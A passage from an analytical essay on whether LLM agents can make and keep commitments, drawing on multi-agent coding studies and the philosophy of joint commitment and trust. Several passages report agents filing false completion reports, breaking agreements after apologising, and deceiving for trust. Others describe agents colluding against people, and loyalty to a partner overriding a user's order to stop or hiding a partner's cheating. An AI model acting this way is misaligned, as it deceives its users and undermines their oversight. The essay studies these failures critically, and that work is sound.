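We also can't tell what an LLM agent believes as easily as we can read what it has sent. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Munindar Singh avoided this problem by defining a social commitment as a public relation between agents that doesn't depend on their states of mind. Like the assistant's promise to book a room for Alice, it has a debtor, a creditor, a condition and a promised action.

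Software can store such a commitment as a record and update it as things happen. For example, agent A might promise agent B that the merged get() function will begin with the bypass check, provided B leaves that part of the file alone.

| Event | Effect on the commitment |
|---|---|
| A makes the promise | It exists, but depends on B's leaving the code alone |
| B leaves the code alone | A's obligation becomes unconditional |
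| The merged code contains the check | A has discharged it |
| The deadline passes without the check | A has violated it |
| A withdraws | A has cancelled it, perhaps at a penalty |
| B no longer wants the check | B releases A |
| A passes the job to agent C | C becomes the debtor |
| B passes its claim to agent D | D becomes the creditor |

The record makes it clear who owes what to whom, which is often unclear from the agents' messages. But it still describes a one-way commitment. If B owes A something in return, that takes a second record, and A could release B from it without affecting what A owes. Two such records don't make a joint commitment in Gilbert's sense, because neither party can end a joint commitment alone.

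A record is also only as reliable as the evidence for its status. If the software marks the bypass check as delivered because A says so, it stores a false report, just as assistants that kept their own ledgers stored invalid cancellations. To prevent this, something other than A has to inspect the code.

### Checking code against an agreement

Stanford HAI's article suggests that developers could build contract-like agreements, with signatures, into agents' tools. In *AECP*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system roughly like this. A lead agent divides a project into modules, and several workers build them in parallel. Workers can't message each other. Instead, a worker records what its module will provide, including the names of its functions, how to call them and what they return. The software then creates placeholders with those names, so other workers can write code that uses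 the module before it exists.

When the worker submits the finished module, the software compares it with the record and rejects it if they don't match. The worker can then correct the code or change the agreement. If it changes the agreement, the software stops any worker that depends on the changed part from finishing until that worker has read the new version. The other workers don't have to consent to the change or release the worker from the original agreement.

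A second kind of record holds useful discoveries, for example that a function returns nothing when a user doesn't exist. The software shows these to any worker that opens the relevant code, so no worker has to remember to pass them on or check for messages.

Xue and colleagues tested five models on three sets of projects. On average, the system passed 52% of the tests, compared with 47% for a single agent and about 41% for a similar team that exchanged free messages. It finished 16.5% faster than that team but used 46% more tokens than a single agent. These comparisons evaluate the whole system, so they don't show how much the recorded agreements contributed.

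The gain was also small for the strongest model tested. Opus 4.8 scored 0.68 with the system and 0.65 alone on one set of projects, but 0.70 and 0.71 on another. When its lead could choose the team's size, it assigned a single worker to 39 of 104 projects, which left no promises between workers to break. Those projects took 46% less time than with three workers and scored just as well.

In 54% of projects run with Opus 4.6, the software found at least one submission that departed from its recorded agreement. Workers had written these agreements and could reread them, so recording a promise isn't enough to make an agent keep it.

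But the software would probably not have detected that the bypass check was missing, because it reads the code without running it and looks at things like names, inputs and result types. A get() function with the right name and inputs would pass even if its first five lines were missing, unless the check had changed something visible from outside the function. To catch that, the agents would need to agree on a test that fails when the check is absent.

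#### Rules that outlast the agents

Relic, Du and colleagues' system, lets agents adopt general rules as well as make particular promises. When agents keep running into the same problem, one can propose a rule, for example that a second agent must review any change to shared code and that the tests must be up to date. If the team approves the rule, the software uses it to determine which agent acts next and to block work that lacks the required evidence.

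To find out whether enforcement matters, the researchers tested new teams of GPT-5.6 Terra agents with and without a set of rules. On a measure of how correctly their programs behaved, teams without the rules scored 25.4%, teams that could read the rules scored 34.6%, and teams whose software also enforced them scored 41.2%. The written rules account for more than half of the total gain, so the agents paid considerable attention to them even without enforcement.

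In the main experiment, which covered three models, letting teams make and enforce such rules raised the share of requirements they fully met from 14.1% to 19.8%. It also raised the average number of tokens used per run from 4.3 million to 7.3 million.

The rules apply to roles, so if a reviewer leaves, the next agent in that role has to follow a rule it never agreed to and may not know about. An employee who takes over a colleague's job accepts its duties by taking the job, but a newly started agent hasn't accepted any. The rule can still make the agent behave like a committed partner.

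### Needing fewer promises

Agents can also work in ways that don't require promises. The simplest is to take turns, so that the second agent starts from the first one's finished code and doesn't have to rely on what the first said it would do. In Mediratta and colleagues' study, taking turns raised Opus 4.8's success on contradictory tasks from 16% to 54%, using almost the same number of tokens. Success on complementary tasks rose from 57% to 77%, but with only 35 tasks, that difference could be due to chance.

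Even when agents took turns, the second agent overwrote the first one's work in 23% of hand-offs on contradictory tasks. When agents could see who had made each edit, the overwrite rate across both kinds of task rose from 15% to 30%. The transcripts suggest that agents often mistook another agent's edits for failed attempts at their own task. Without that history, they sometimes treated the same code as part of the program and built on it.

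Turn-taking is also slow, and Mediratta and colleagues argue that it would be hopeless with hundreds of agents. Ideally, agents would take turns only when their work overlaps. In *Claim Plane*, Nikolaev (2026) tried this with 30 pairs of features from CooperBench, and half of the pairs conflicted. A planning model first declared which parts of the code each agent would need to edit. A strict version made agents take turns if their declared parts overlapped. A flexible version reserved only the parts they were sure to need, and stopped any agent that tried to edit code outside its declaration. Each version ran 90 times.

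| Arrangement | Pairs solved | Runs in which agents took turns | Estimated time | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 23.3% | 0% | 134 s | $0.028 |
| Strict | 50.0% | 96.7% | 188 s | $0.092 |
| Flexible | 22.2% | 40.0% | 172 s | $0.085 |
| Always taking turns | 50.0% | 100% | 181 s | $0.025 |

The strict version doubled the success rate, but only by making the agents take turns nearly every time, including in 42 of 45 runs with features that didn't conflict. It did no better than having the agents always take turns, and it cost almost four times as much, mainly because of the planning. The flexible version was better at telling conflicts from harmless overlaps, but it stopped 46 of the 90 runs because an agent tried to edit something undeclared. In 45 of those, the plan listed the right file but not the right part of it.

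The flexible version let agents claim extra code only if the plan had listed it as a possibility, and it had no way to approve anything else. A person who needed to change another line would ask whether that was all right. Programmers often find out what they need to change only while changing it, so a system that replaces promises with permissions needs some way to renegotiate those permissions.

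*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) instead uses a planner that gives each agent separate files where possible and decides the order in which to merge their work. In the main experiment, one agent changed an invoice to store an amount in cents rather than dollars, under a new name, while another wrote code to add up invoices. Their changes merged without conflict, but the total was wrong if the second agent still relied on the old version.

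Opus 4.8 failed in all 15 runs without coordination and in all 15 with only a vague warning that a teammate might be editing a file. With the planner, it succeeded in all 15. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, succeeded in three of five runs with the planner and in none without it.

But the planner also told the second agent exactly what would change and instructed it to write for the new version. The vague warning did neither, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from scheduling and how much came from a clear message, which a conscientious teammate could have sent. Muku also specified by hand which files each task needed, the step that caused most of the trouble in Nikolaev's flexible version.

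A schedule still depends on agents following it. In a separate test with Opus 4.8, Muku told five agents to keep out of a file, and none of them edited it. They had no apparent reason to, so the test doesn't show what an agent would do if editing a teammate's file were the quickest way to finish its own work.

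## Whether an AI agent can be bound, and what others may rely on

An AI agent that showed every marker of joint commitment still might not be jointly committed to anything. It might turn down better-rewarded work to finish its pages of a manual, call back a partner that had gone silent, protest when the partner broke their agreement, and ask to be released before stopping. Some philosophers think this would be enough for joint commitment, while others think the agent would need something more but disagree about what.

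### Real intentions and mutual recognition

On the most demanding view, partners must recognise each other as beings with reasons. Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, describe a playwright and an actor putting on a play. The actor may not know why a scene is there, but she can rely on the playwright to know. Each understands what they are doing together and knows that the other does too. The playwright then replaces her with software that reads the lines aloud. Zhang and Varshney argue that he now works alone, because the software isn't conscious and has no grasp of an aim they share. They think a better simulation would only isolate him further.

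The example makes Zhang and Varshney's case look easier to make than it is. Unlike software that reads lines aloud, an LLM agent can ask what a scene is for and explain its own choices. Zhang and Varshney would call this a simulation of giving reasons, but that reply assumes both that AI systems lack consciousness and that a partner must be conscious.

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that language models lack the kind of agency that moral responsibility requires, because they calculate probabilities for the next piece of text and then sample from them. But the random draw can't be the obstacle. An operator can remove it by having the model always take the most probable option, and nobody would think that this had turned the model into an agent. The paper needs to show the harder claim that nothing built on such predictions could act for a reason.

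Gilbert requires less, since her partners need only express readiness to commit, under common knowledge. But a parrot that says "Shall we?" expresses no readiness to do anything, so we still need an account of what would make an AI agent's "Yes, let's" different.

Looking inside the model may not settle this. In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) reviews attempts to read beliefs from a model's internal activity and finds that they can fail on something as simple as negation. Another method treats the probability that a model will agree with a sentence as the model's degree of belief in it. This works only if the model aims only to tell the truth, so the method can't account for lying.

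### Answering for a breach

Some philosophers care more about what happens when an agent fails to do what it agreed to do than about what it had in mind when it agreed. If Marta demands that José walk on, he can explain, apologise or admit that he has no excuse, but making the same demand of a jammed printer is pointless. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes two camps on whether AI systems can be moral agents. On accommodating views, a system could be one if its organisation were complex enough to support rationality, interaction and normative judgement. On sceptical views, current systems lack consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons.

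Sceptics can draw a good argument from a debate about companies. *Trusting groups* (Bennett, 2023) describes the view that someone who resents a wrong wants the wrongdoer to feel the pain of it. A company can't feel anything, so anger at a company is more like anger at a broken machine. On this view, an agent that writes "I'm so sorry" and feels nothing can't give its partner what the partner wants either. Bennett also cites Björnsson and Hess's reply that companies can have a functional equivalent of guilt. An agent might have one too, if admitting fault reliably led it to change its conduct. The Mistral agents that apologised and then defected did not meet even this standard.

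People can owe things they can't answer for, and this is the main difficulty with requiring answerability. Someone who borrows money and then falls into a coma still owes the money. A three-year-old can answer for very little, yet psychologists test three-year-olds for joint commitment. A defender of the requirement could say that such people belong to a kind that can normally answer, or that they will be able to answer later. It is less clear what "later" means for an AI agent that stops running when it sends its last message.

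### A behavioural test for commitment

It would be simpler to say that an agent is committed if it has a stable disposition to do its part. This view needs no theory of consciousness, and it gives partners the thing they most want. Fleig-Goldstein thinks a bare disposition is too little. A dog may have learned not to take food from the table and still take it once the temptation grows. So Fleig-Goldstein looks at what a system does when following a norm becomes harder or easier. Applied to two agents that have agreed to proofread alternate pages, the test would go like this:

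1. Choose a goal, such as finishing the even pages, without assuming anything about what the agent wants.
2. Change something that affects how hard the goal is. The experimenter could cut the agent's time, expand its memory or send it a misleading message.
3. See whether the agent still does as well as anything with those limits could, switching methods if it has to.

Fleig-Goldstein calls this capacity meta-reflection and argues that it is necessary and sufficient for having a commitment to a norm. Changes that don't affect the difficulty don't count, so proofreading equally well when the type is blue doesn't show that an agent has this capacity.

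The limits under which a system fails are the bounds of its commitment. If *B*(*x*) is the set of bounds for system *x*, then *x* is more strongly committed than *y* when

*B*(*x*) ⊊ *B*(*y*)

which means that *x* fails only where *y* also fails, and *y* fails in some further case. A vegan who would eat meat only when starving is more committed than one who would eat it when starving or to be polite. But we can't rank someone who would eat it only when starving against someone who would do so only to be polite, because neither set contains the other.

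By this standard, even old language models had weak commitments. When a user insisted that 3 + 3 = 7, GPT-3 would often agree, while GPT-4 stuck to 6. Fleig-Goldstein counts GPT-4's resistance as a limited but genuine commitment to rational norms. By the same reasoning, a deceptive agent that keeps promises only to win trust has a real commitment to keeping them, which lasts until betrayal serves its larger aim. Its partner can't tell when that will be from promises the agent kept under easier conditions.

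The room-booking experiments show how hard the test is to apply to LLM agents. GPT-6.1 Sol largely stopped dropping promises on a colleague's word once its instructions said who could cancel them. It may have been committed to keeping its promises all along but not known who could cancel them, or the instructions may have given it a new goal. Fleig-Goldstein separates such cases in people by removing a limitation and seeing whether their behaviour changes. With a language model, the same sentence in a prompt can both remove a limitation and set a goal.

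A more serious objection is that a commitment of this kind isn't owed to anyone. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a smart toaster would be committed to toasting bread if it kept toasting when unplugged, fetched bread from the bread box and ordered more when the box was empty. But the toaster wouldn't owe this to anyone, and nobody would be in a position to release it. The test could be extended to cover this by making the goal "finish the pages unless my partner releases me". An agent that passed would distinguish its partner, who has the standing to release it, from others who don't, though a critic could still say that it was following a complicated norm and owed its partner nothing.

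#### Excuses that fit machines

The account is more useful on what should happen after a failure. Fleig-Goldstein imagines someone who has committed to writing a paper with a colleague. Losing a grant or a spouse may excuse them, but a consuming new Lego hobby won't. A failure is excusable if it comes from limits the agent can't reasonably improve. If the agent can improve them, the failure is blameworthy but forgivable. An agent that can't improve enough to be dependable isn't competent, and blaming it makes no sense.

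People have long practice in sorting each other's excuses this way, but much less with a partner that loses track of information in the middle of a long document, or does worse on a small task because it is part of a larger one. We know how to judge a colleague who leaves a third of their messages unread, but when a coding agent does the same, it isn't obvious whether to blame the agent or the software that failed to show it the messages.

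### Junior partners and simpler creatures

An agent might take part in a joint action without being a full party to it. Strasser and Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Quasi-Sociality*, look for concepts that fall between using a tool and interacting with a proper social partner, and consider whether future LLMs might be "junior participants in asymmetric joint actions". Strasser (2024) argues that philosophers describe ideal cases rarely found in everyday life, so children, animals and artificial systems "fall through the conceptual net". When a parent and a toddler lay the table together, the parent does most of the planning and keeps the activity going. It would be odd to say the parent is using the toddler as a tool, or that the two aren't acting together.

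But someone can be a junior partner in an action without being a junior partner in a commitment. If the toddler wanders off with a spoon, the parent has hardly any grounds for complaint, but a parent who promised to lay the table together and then left would have let the toddler down. The senior partner mostly owes the junior one, rather than the reverse. People usually want the opposite with an AI agent. They want it to owe them its part while they remain free to stop whenever they like, which is much closer to a one-way promise than to a joint commitment.

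Asarnow, in *Shared Agency without Shared Intention*, lowers the requirements in a different way. Bratman's partners have intentions that form part of longer plans, which small children and many animals may lack. Asarnow imagines a series of creatures that have beliefs and desires but can't make such plans, then adds features such as a "taste for sociality", an understanding of other minds and acceptance of some norms of rationality. The resulting creatures can do together nearly everything that Bratman's planners can. Asarnow concludes that if the planners share agency, these creatures do too, and that their social life differs only in that it doesn't extend over time.

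This helps the case for AI agents, because poor long-term planning doesn't disqualify them. Two agents could act together within a single run without either having a plan for next week. But the creatures do have beliefs and desires, so a sceptic will still ask whether AI agents do. Asarnow also sets aside Gilbert's approach, so the argument leaves open whether the creatures owe each other anything. And the creatures can't stay committed over time, as many promises require. An agent that agrees on Wednesday to do something on Friday has to remain committed through Thursday.

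### Which thing made the promise

Suppose Alice's office assistant promises on Wednesday to book the Maple room for Friday, and its operator changes the software on Thursday. Even if the promise was binding, we need to know what made it. It could be the run (the stretch of activity in which the assistant wrote the promise), the model (which many runs use at once), or the company that operates the assistant.

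| What happens on Thursday | If the run is bound | If the model is bound | If the company is bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software restarts | The party that promised is gone | The promise stands | The promise stands |
| The company switches to a new model | The party that promised is gone | The old model still owes the room but can't book it | The promise stands |
| The company starts a second copy | The copy owes nothing | Both copies owe the same room | The company owes one room |
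| Someone deletes the record | The party that promised is gone | The model owes a room it knows nothing about | The promise stands, and the company may be at fault |

One candidate for what is bound is the run, since it alone exchanged messages with Alice. But the run ends before Friday, and if only the run were bound, most promises about the future would be worthless. The model lasts longer and has the dispositions that made the promise credible. Yet the same model may be working for thousands of other people, and it would be strange if a promise to Alice bound a copy that is helping her competitor.

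The company is the most useful party for Alice, because it will still exist on Friday and can receive a complaint and put things right. But it may object that it never authorised the promise. Tang and colleagues note that software researchers have long distinguished what an agent can commit itself to from what it can commit others to. An assistant that promises a free room commits the company only if the company has given it the power to do so, or has led people to think it has that power. Without clear rules, there may be what Fleig-Goldstein and others call a responsibility gap, where it is hard to hold either the system or its maker responsible.

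If the company is treated as the party, two agents run by the same company couldn't be jointly committed, which is awkward for teams of agents. If one company runs both of the agents that agreed to proofread a manual, it has made an agreement with itself, and a single party can change its mind alone, as Sophia could about lunch.

Another candidate is the character that people think they are talking to. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) discusses users who became convinced that they had "awakened" a conscious being with a name such as Aura. Congdon considers this an illusion at best, but thinks there seems to be some "quasi-persistent identity" that people talk to when they use ChatGPT or Claude. The office assistant also has such an identity, made up of its name, records and duties, and a new model could take it over as a new treasurer takes over a club's debts.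 Attaching promises to this identity seems the best way to keep track of them within an office. But the club pays the treasurer's debts, and the assistant would likewise need the company to back its promises.

#### Agents that act for an owner

An agent may also make an agreement on behalf of one person. If Alice's agent and Bob's agent agree that Alice and Bob will carry a table on Saturday, the natural parties are Alice and Bob. On Gilbert's account, people can express readiness to let someone else decide for them, so Alice and Bob could become jointly committed without speaking to each other, provided each knows that the other has authorised an agent to decide for them. If Alice only asked her agent to find out whether Bob was free, she has not agreed to anything.

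People apply social norms to AI agents, though not quite the ones they apply to each other. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports two experiments with 2,658 participants on LLMs that divide money on someone's behalf. Participants disapproved of low offers more when an LLM made them than when a person did. In the ultimatum game, where the other player can reject an offer and leave both with nothing, they thought it more appropriate to reject a generous offer if it came from an LLM, but did not think this about low offers. The experiments concern fairness rather than promises, so they don't show whether people would hold the LLM or its owner to an agreement.

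### Relying and trusting

Alice might count on her assistant to book a room because she has noticed that it nearly always books the rooms it says it will, or because she thinks it owes her the booking. The philosopher Katherine Hawley built an account of trust on this difference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells an example in which someone regularly brings too much lunch to work because they misjudge how much they need. A colleague could come to rely on the leftovers. But if the lunch is smaller one day, the colleague has no right to feel let down, because nobody had a commitment to provide leftovers.

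Hawley holds that trusting people to do something means believing they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. Distrusting them means believing they have the commitment but won't meet it. If an agent can't have commitments, it is neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, and Alice can only ask how reliable it is.

Reliability may be all Alice needs for ordinary bookings, but a prediction depends on the cases it is based on. If the assistant has kept 500 promises when nobody interfered, that is weak evidence of what it will do when Alice's manager presses it to break one. A person who recognises an obligation to Alice has a reason to resist the manager even if they have never faced such pressure before, whereas someone has to test how an agent responds to it.

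Bennett shows that people can rely on others without trusting them, as when a corrupt politician relies on the courts to fail. Hawley doubted that anyone can trust a group in the full sense, partly because she thought that resentment towards groups is really aimed at their members or at society. Her doubt matters here because the company was the most plausible party to the assistant's promise. Bennett replies that trust in a group needn't depend on resentment, and can instead consist in a favourable view of the group's commitments and its capacity to act on them.

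Checkable records allow people to work with agents they have no grounds to trust. In Bennett's example, a resident who worries that a local factory is polluting the water can take the company's word, read the evidence it has given to a regulator, or test the water herself. Only the first option involves trusting what the company says. Similarly, Alice can believe her assistant when it says "Booked", read its log, or look at the room calendar.

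Kelsall, another philosopher, keeps Hawley's idea of commitment but argues that trust doesn't require reliance. Part of the argument is that people come to trust each other again after a betrayal, which a theory of trust as reliance can't explain. A carrier might trust a friend who once walked off, but still make sure that a neighbour is at home to help. Alice has no obvious reason to rebuild trust in this way with an assistant that dropped her booking. She can ask the operator to fix the assistant, and instead of remorse she will want to see test results.

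### Do people feel bound to machines?

People can feel committed to a machine whether or not it can be committed to them. Michael, Sebanz and Knoblich's account predicts that a partner's effort strengthens this feeling. Székely, Powell and colleagues, in *The Perception of a Robot Partner's Effort Elicits a Sense of Commitment*, had 26 people play the computer game Snake with what they believed was a humanoid robot called iCub, with the person steering left and right and the partner steering up and down. Before each round, the partner supposedly had to decipher either 3 or 12 distorted characters to unlock the game. The apples the snake collects then appeared more and more slowly, until the person got bored and pressed a button to finish.

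People played for an average of 83.5 seconds after the partner had done the harder task and 74.0 seconds after the easier one. No robot was actually playing, so the partner made no real effort. The harder task also made people wait 16 to 20 seconds instead of 4 to 8, and they may have played longer to make the wait worthwhile. An earlier experiment counts against this explanation, because people in it were told truthfully that their partner was an algorithm, and effort had no reliable effect. But the researchers compared results from separate experiments and did not directly test whether the effect differed between them.

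*A Humanoid Robot's Effortful Adaptation Boosts Partners' Commitment*, by Vignolo, Powell and colleagues, describes an experiment in which a real iCub robot taught people sequences of movements. If they needed a second demonstration, the robot either slowed down or rushed. They later had to teach the robot words by drawing letters in the air, and to repeat any it hadn't understood. They took more trouble for the robot that had slowed down, but only if they had met the rushing version first. Perhaps they were responding more to an improvement in the robot's behaviour than to its effort.

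In *Promises and trust in human-robot interaction*, a promise from a humanoid robot increased people's trust in it, but only among those who saw it as very similar to a human. The pattern was similar with a human partner but did not appear with a plain computer box. Salice and Michael (2017) point to a further obstacle in *Joint commitments and group identification*. A joint commitment belongs to a group, so to make one with a robot, people would have to see themselves and the robot as members of the same group.

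#### Keeping agreements with AI agents

These studies measure patience and trust. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) measured whether people keep their word. Its 1,152 participants played prisoner's dilemmas with a new partner each round and exchanged messages before choosing. The researchers told them whether each partner was a person or a machine. The AI agents were LLMs instructed to be cooperative, selfish, or fair. The fair agents were told to balance their own interest against the common interest. Partners in every type of pairing often agreed to cooperate, and the table shows how often each side then broke the agreement.

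| Partner | People broke the agreement | The partner broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 45.2% | 45.2% |
| Fair AI agent | 56.8% | 9.6% |
| Cooperative AI agent | 68.2% | 0% |
| Selfish AI agent | 79.2% | 71.7% |

People broke about two thirds of their agreements with the cooperative agents, which never broke one. Participants did this even though they rated both the cooperative and the fair agents as more trustworthy than human partners. They apparently relied on the cooperative agents to keep agreements that they felt free to break themselves.

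The stakes differ between human and AI partners, so these results don't by themselves show that people feel less obliged to machines. Defecting against a person leaves that person worse off, whereas an AI agent has no use for its winnings. Wang and colleagues emphasise that people's overall cooperation with fair agents was about the same as with other people. This is partly because people reached more agreements with the fair agents, and they still differed in how often they broke agreements with each kind of partner. The fair agents did better than the cooperative ones, but we can't tell whether this was because the fair agents occasionally broke their word, since the two had different instructions throughout.

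PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes experiments in which people withheld trust when they knew an AI was involved, but behaved as they would with a person when they were unsure. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), 83.3% of participants expressed more moral condemnation of an LLM agent that betrayed them than of a simpler, rule-based one. The researchers suggest that the LLM's natural language made it seem more human. If so, people may blame an agent because of how it talks, regardless of whether it can have obligations to them.

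### Partners that can't blame each other

A human carrier who hears "You said you'd help!" learns that they have let someone down, probably feels bad about it and has a chance to make amends. If neither partner can blame or be blamed, something else has to take the place of blame, such as tests, fines or a record that future partners can read. An agent that keeps failing can lose its place on the team, which Fleig-Goldstein would regard as a finding of incompetence, not a punishment.

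Agents can write messages that assign blame, but their judgements may differ from people's. In *Actual or counterfactual?*, Bigelow, Xiang and colleagues asked ten language models to assign responsibility in a collaborative task. People go by how much effort each partner made or could have made, whereas the models mostly went by force, and the difference showed up when the collaboration failed. Suppose two people drop a table they are carrying because the strong one barely tried, though the weak one strained. People would tend to blame the strong one, but a model that considered only force might blame the weak one. A team that let such a model decide who had broken a commitment could penalise agents for being less capable.

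Software substitutes for commitment don't supply a partner who is wronged when an agent quits. If one proofreading agent abandons its pages, the other may have more to do, but as far as anyone knows it has lost nothing it cares about. The loss falls on the person waiting for the manual. This affects who can release an agent from its task, as well as who can blame it for quitting. When a human carrier says "That's fine, let's stop", they give up something of their own. An agent that says the same to its partner gives up something that belongs to the person they both work for, so its permission shouldn't be enough unless that person has authorised it to decide.

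### Loyalty to a partner and duty to a user

The more firmly agents bind themselves to each other, the more it matters whether they put their users' instructions first. Suppose a user tells an agent to stop working on a joint project and its partner refuses to release it. On Gilbert's account, the agent would break the joint commitment by stopping. An agent that gave the commitment more weight than the instruction would be loyal to its partner, but it would be dangerous as an assistant because it would keep working after its user told it to stop.

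Loyalty could also keep agents quiet. If an agent said nothing about a partner's cheating, as most three-year-olds said nothing about the puppet's, people would lack the information they need to correct the partner's behavior. Agents can cooperate against people's interests without loyalty, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face may have done, but loyalty would make such groups harder to break up.

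When agents have different owners, a commitment between them can also conflict with what one owner wants. A buyer's agent might agree with a seller's agent to settle on a price by Friday, then find a cheaper seller on Thursday. The buyer may want its agent to switch, but the seller's agent has been turning other customers away. Human employees face the same problem, and usually deal with it by promising only what their job allows.

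On Gilbert's account, partners can agree on looser terms at the start, as Patty and Fred did, so two agents could agree to work together "unless the person I work for tells me to stop". They could add a duty to give notice. The exit condition would weaken the assurance they give each other. The seller's agent could count on the buyer's agent not to quit for reasons of its own, but it couldn't count on the buyer not to end the work. A seller who wants that assurance needs a promise from the buyer.
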